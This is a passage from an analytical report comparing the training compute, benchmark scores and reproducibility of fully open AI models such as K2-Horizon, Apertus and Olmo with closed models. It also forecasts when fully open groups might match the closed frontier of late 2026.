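| Estimated compute (FLOP) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
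| Ratio to Apertus 1.0 70B | 3 | 10 | 56 | 74 |
| Ratio to Marin 535B | 8 | 24 | 140 | 190 |
| Ratio to K2-Horizon 375B | 8 | 26 | 150 | 200 |
| Ratio to Olmo 3 32B | 19 | 60 | 350 | 450 |

The estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 are the firmer ones. Epoch AI labels those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

The eleven models with a compute figure in the first table used a total of about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than GPT-4 alone. At the price per operation implied by the Apertus run, a fully open model with GPT-5's compute would cost about $120 million to train, not including experiments. That is more than three-quarters of the five-year budget of Ai2's OMAI project.

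K2-Horizon nevertheless beat GPT-5 on the Artificial Analysis index. No closed model reached 44 on version 4.1 of the index before February 2026, so GPT-5, released in August 2025, must have scored below 44. IFM passed GPT-5 13 months after its release, using about one twenty-sixth of the compute.

That comparison favors IFM because it leaves out the compute other developers had already used to train models that K2-Horizon relied on. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-OSS-120B took 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and Qwen3-32B took 7.1 × 10²⁴. These two models generated most of K2-Horizon's synthetic pretraining text, and training them took almost five times as much compute in total as training K2-Horizon. IFM could use both for free, so the low figure is a fair measure of the compute IFM needed, but it understates what a group would need if it had no other models to learn from.

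### Why more compute has not meant better models

MBZUAI launched K2-Horizon as the world's largest fully open models. They were the largest by parameter count, but the 70B Apertus took 2.7 times as much compute, or about three times as much with the extra training for version 1.5. K2-Horizon is still far more capable. It scores about as high as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has an ECI score of 152.6, while Apertus 1.5 is probably below Llama 3.3's 127.5. A gap of 25 points is about the difference between GPT-4 and Sonnet 4.6, which came out almost three years apart. This estimate is rough because it mixes two indexes, but no plausible error would put Apertus ahead.

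Model design could explain much of the difference in efficiency. Marin found that its mixture of experts needed 6.7 times less compute than its dense recipe for the same result. IFM's 36B-A4B model nearly matched its dense 32B model with a seventh of the compute. If K2-Horizon's largest model gained as much from its design, its training was equivalent to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of dense training, or 2.5 times what the Swiss team used.

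But design can't explain why Apertus trails other dense models. Llama 3.3 70B has the same number of parameters as Apertus 1.0 and used almost the same training compute, 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Llama still scored higher than Apertus 1.5 on 17 of 19 tests. The difference must come from the training text, the training settings and post-training. The Swiss team's low learning rate and large share of non-English text are likely causes.

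Post-training can matter more than any of these. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1 on the ECI. R1, which DeepSeek made from V3, scores 139.9 with only about 6 percent more total compute. By December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 had reached 146.5 with 27 percent more compute than V3. The best closed score rose by about 11 points between the releases of V3 and V3.2, so DeepSeek gained slightly on the leaders, mostly by improving a model of the same size.

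K2-Horizon followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Its final round of imitation used about 2 percent of its total compute and raised its score on command-line tasks from 46 to 70. Olmo 3 Think scored 72 points higher than its predecessor in competition mathematics while using slightly less pretraining compute.

Among closed models, more compute doesn't always mean a higher score either. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took almost six times as much compute as GPT-5, but GPT-4.5 scores 12 points lower.

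Compute still limits what an open group can do. The group needs it for the experiments that find a good recipe, for long reinforcement learning runs, and for training models large enough to hold a lot of knowledge. K2-Horizon is weakest on expert science questions, where imitating an agent's habits helps least. But *K2-Horizon* reports that the model beat two variants of GPT-5.6 at customer service and one of them at using software tools. The six-month lag is therefore an average across tasks, and K2-Horizon is almost level with closed models on some and much further behind on others.

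Nobody has trained the same large model with and without IFM's synthetic text, so the text's share of the gain is unknown. Marin's 535B model will be a useful comparison once the team finishes post-training it. It has almost the same number of active parameters as K2-Horizon and took slightly more compute, so any large difference in their scores should come mainly from data and post-training.

### Has anyone rerun a large training?

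No outside group is known to have repeated the full training of a large fully open model. The main reason is probably cost. Repeating Apertus's training would cost about $12 million in computing and produce a model that anyone can already download. A group with that much money would rather train a better one.

Outsiders have repeated parts of the process. The Swiss team's test on OLMo 2's text covered about 2 percent of the 7B model's run, but the team was trying out a different training method, not checking Ai2's result.

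AMD went further with its earlier Instella-3B (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Instella*). It adapted Ai2's training code, used Ai2's tokenizer and trained the model from scratch on 4.07 trillion tokens of a data mixture Ai2 had published. AMD changed the model's size and design and used 128 of its own chips instead of NVIDIA's. Instella-3B outperformed earlier fully open models of similar size.

Instella-3B is good evidence that another organisation can use Ai2's materials, even on different hardware, but it doesn't show whether repeating Ai2's own run would give the same model. AMD did repeat one stage of its own training. It trained on the last 58 billion tokens three times with different random seeds, then merged the three sets of weights into a better model. That is closer to a true rerun, but the same team did it, and it covers less than 2 percent of the tokens.

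IFM's release provides another partial check on its recipe. IFM trained four K2-Horizon models of very different sizes on the same corpus, with settings scaled to match, and their loss curves were nearly identical after it adjusted for size. This suggests that the recipe behaves predictably, though here too one organisation ran all the models on its own software.

A full rerun of a small model is affordable. Pretraining the smallest K2-Horizon would cost about $50,000 at the Swiss team's training speed and $2 per chip-hour. For the largest, a group could train from one published checkpoint to the next and compare its result with the published one. IFM published 68 checkpoints, so an average stretch would take about 32,000 chip-hours, or $65,000. The group would also need the optimiser's state, the running averages that determine how far each step moves the weights.

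Even a well-funded rerun could not follow the original exactly. IFM went back to earlier checkpoints 40 times when the largest model became unstable. On other machines, the same jumps in prediction error might not occur, or different ones might, so the second team would have to make its own decisions. The useful test is whether the finished model scores about the same, and no one has yet done this with a model of this size.

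### When the abilities of late 2026 could be openly reproducible

Suppose that the target is the score of the best closed model on sale on 1 December 2026. On 3 September, K2-Horizon roughly matched the closed models of 5 March. To reach the target, fully open groups have to cover the 271 days of closed progress between 5 March and 1 December. Let v be the number of days of closed progress they cover in one day. The date of the match is then

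T = 3 September 2026 + 271 / v

If v is 1, the lag stays constant. If v is higher, it shrinks.

| v | What it assumes | Match | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Fully open groups keep gaining as they did from 2025 to 2026 | March 2027 | 3 |
| 1 | The lag stays constant | June 2027 | 6 |
| 0.67 | Closed progress speeds up by half and open progress does not | October 2027 | 10 |
| 0.5 | Closed progress doubles in speed and open progress does not | February 2028 | 15 |

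The first row has some support in the record. In the 18 months between OLMo 2 32B and K2-Horizon, fully open models covered 25 to 36 months of closed-model progress, which makes v between 1.4 and 2. But much of that gain came from learning from open-weight models, which are themselves about three months behind closed ones. Fully open groups can't get much closer than that to closed models by imitation, so March 2027 is close to the earliest plausible date.

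All four dates depend on the same assumptions:

- "Reproducible" means that a group matches the score and publishes its weights, data, code and recipe. The group may train on text from open-weight models, and nobody has to rerun the training.
- The data come out with the weights. IFM took up to three months longer.
- A group happens to release a model at the right moment. IFM's last two major releases were nine months apart, and as of early December 2026 no fully open model is known to have passed K2-Horizon. The closed models it matched are already nine months old.
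- The target excludes models that companies have finished but not released.
- The index measures ability fairly. On private tests the lag would probably be longer.

Most of these make the dates too early. If IFM, a well-funded group, keeps its current pace, the second half of 2027 is a better guess than June. If IFM stopped, the other groups' lags would be a better guide. A 24-month lag, the longer estimate for OLMo 2 32B, would put the match in December 2028, and a lag like Apertus's would put it in spring 2029 or later.

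### A constant lag can hide a growing gap

The assumption that v stays at 1 is demanding, because closed models may be improving faster. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its base models' pretraining loss, measured on its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis of that record by the evaluation group METR, found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

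At the new pace, the loss of OpenAI's models falls as much in six months as it used to in 42. An open group that stays six months behind would therefore trail by what used to be 42 months of progress, and it would have to speed up sevenfold too to keep its lag at six months.

The gap in useful ability may not grow sevenfold, because loss is only a rough guide to what a finished model can do and the record covers one company. But even if closed models only doubled their usual pace of about 14 ECI points a year, a six-month lag would mean a gap of about 14 points instead of seven.

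Open-weight developers seem to have kept up so far. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind on 3 December. But some of OpenAI's gains may not yet have reached the models it sells, so open developers may not yet have had to match them. In the worst case, open groups would keep their old pace while closed ability rose seven times faster, and v would fall to one-seventh. The match would then come in late 2031.

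### What could change the lag

Cheaper training helps open groups reach any fixed level of ability, as the falling cost of matching GPT-2 shows. But closed companies use the same improvements to move further ahead, so falling costs shorten the lag only if open groups benefit more. Open groups do benefit more when a company publishes weights they can learn from, because they don't have to fund the original research.

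Growth in compute has favoured closed companies. The compute used in the largest fully open run grew about 17-fold in the 38 months from BLOOM to Apertus, or 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI's largest run grew about 4.4-fold a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. No known fully open run has used more compute than Apertus since September 2025. GPT-5's run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, so companies don't always put extra chips into a larger final run. They can also use them for experiments and reinforcement learning.

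**AI that does AI research** could help both open groups and closed companies. IFM already relies on models to write training tasks and check for cheating. However, closed companies can use their best models before anyone else. Experiments also need chips, so an assistant that suggests ten times as many good experiments is much less useful to a group with only enough chips to run a few.

Private post-training data probably lengthens the lag the most, because the largest recent gains came from post-training. Outside programming and research, open groups still have few substitutes for the training tasks that companies buy.

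Funding could change the lag fastest. Only one fully open developer is known to have come within six months of closed models, and it depends on a single university in Abu Dhabi. Marin's chip donation lasts one year, and Ai2 lost much of its Olmo team in a few months. Chinese companies could also stop publishing the models that open groups use as teachers. Such a change would set back a fully open project less than others, because another group could continue the work using its data and code.

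### Convergence or permanent catch-up

Cloutier and colleagues expect open-weight models to keep catching up faster, because each era of models has taken half as long to match as the one before. The lag for fully open models has recently shrunk even more, from at least 13 months to about six in a year and a half. If either trend continued for long, open models would almost catch up with closed ones.

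Nathan Lambert expects the opposite, arguing in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that open models are always catching up because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. He thinks the most likely outcome by far is that open models stay six to nine months behind. This forecast covers the best open models of any kind, so fully open ones would usually be later still.

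Lambert also admits to surprise that the gap is so small, given how much more the American companies spend. One possible reason is that ability rises with the logarithm of compute:

ability = a + b × log C

where a and b are constants. Every tenfold increase in compute then adds the same number of points. If a closed company always uses 26 times as much compute as an open group, its lead in points stays the same, however large both budgets become. The formula leaves out better methods and post-training, which explain much of the variation between real models, but it shows how a huge difference in spending can produce a modest and stable lead.

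Evidence since February partly contradicts Lambert's argument that distillation, or copying stronger models, matters less now that models learn from their own experience in reinforcement learning. K2-Horizon gained about three times as much on command-line work from imitation as from reinforcement learning. Even if familiarity with the test explains some of that gain, imitation was clearly still a fast way to catch up in the summer of 2026.

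Learning from other models can't put a group ahead, because it depends on somebody else leading. Lambert thinks open models could win only through a fundamental innovation, such as a hundredfold fall in the cost of training or a way for groups to merge and share expert models. IFM did this kind of merging on a small scale with its five specialist models, but all five came from the same base model and the same institute. Separate groups would probably have to agree on a common base model first, and none of the main projects has yet adopted another's.
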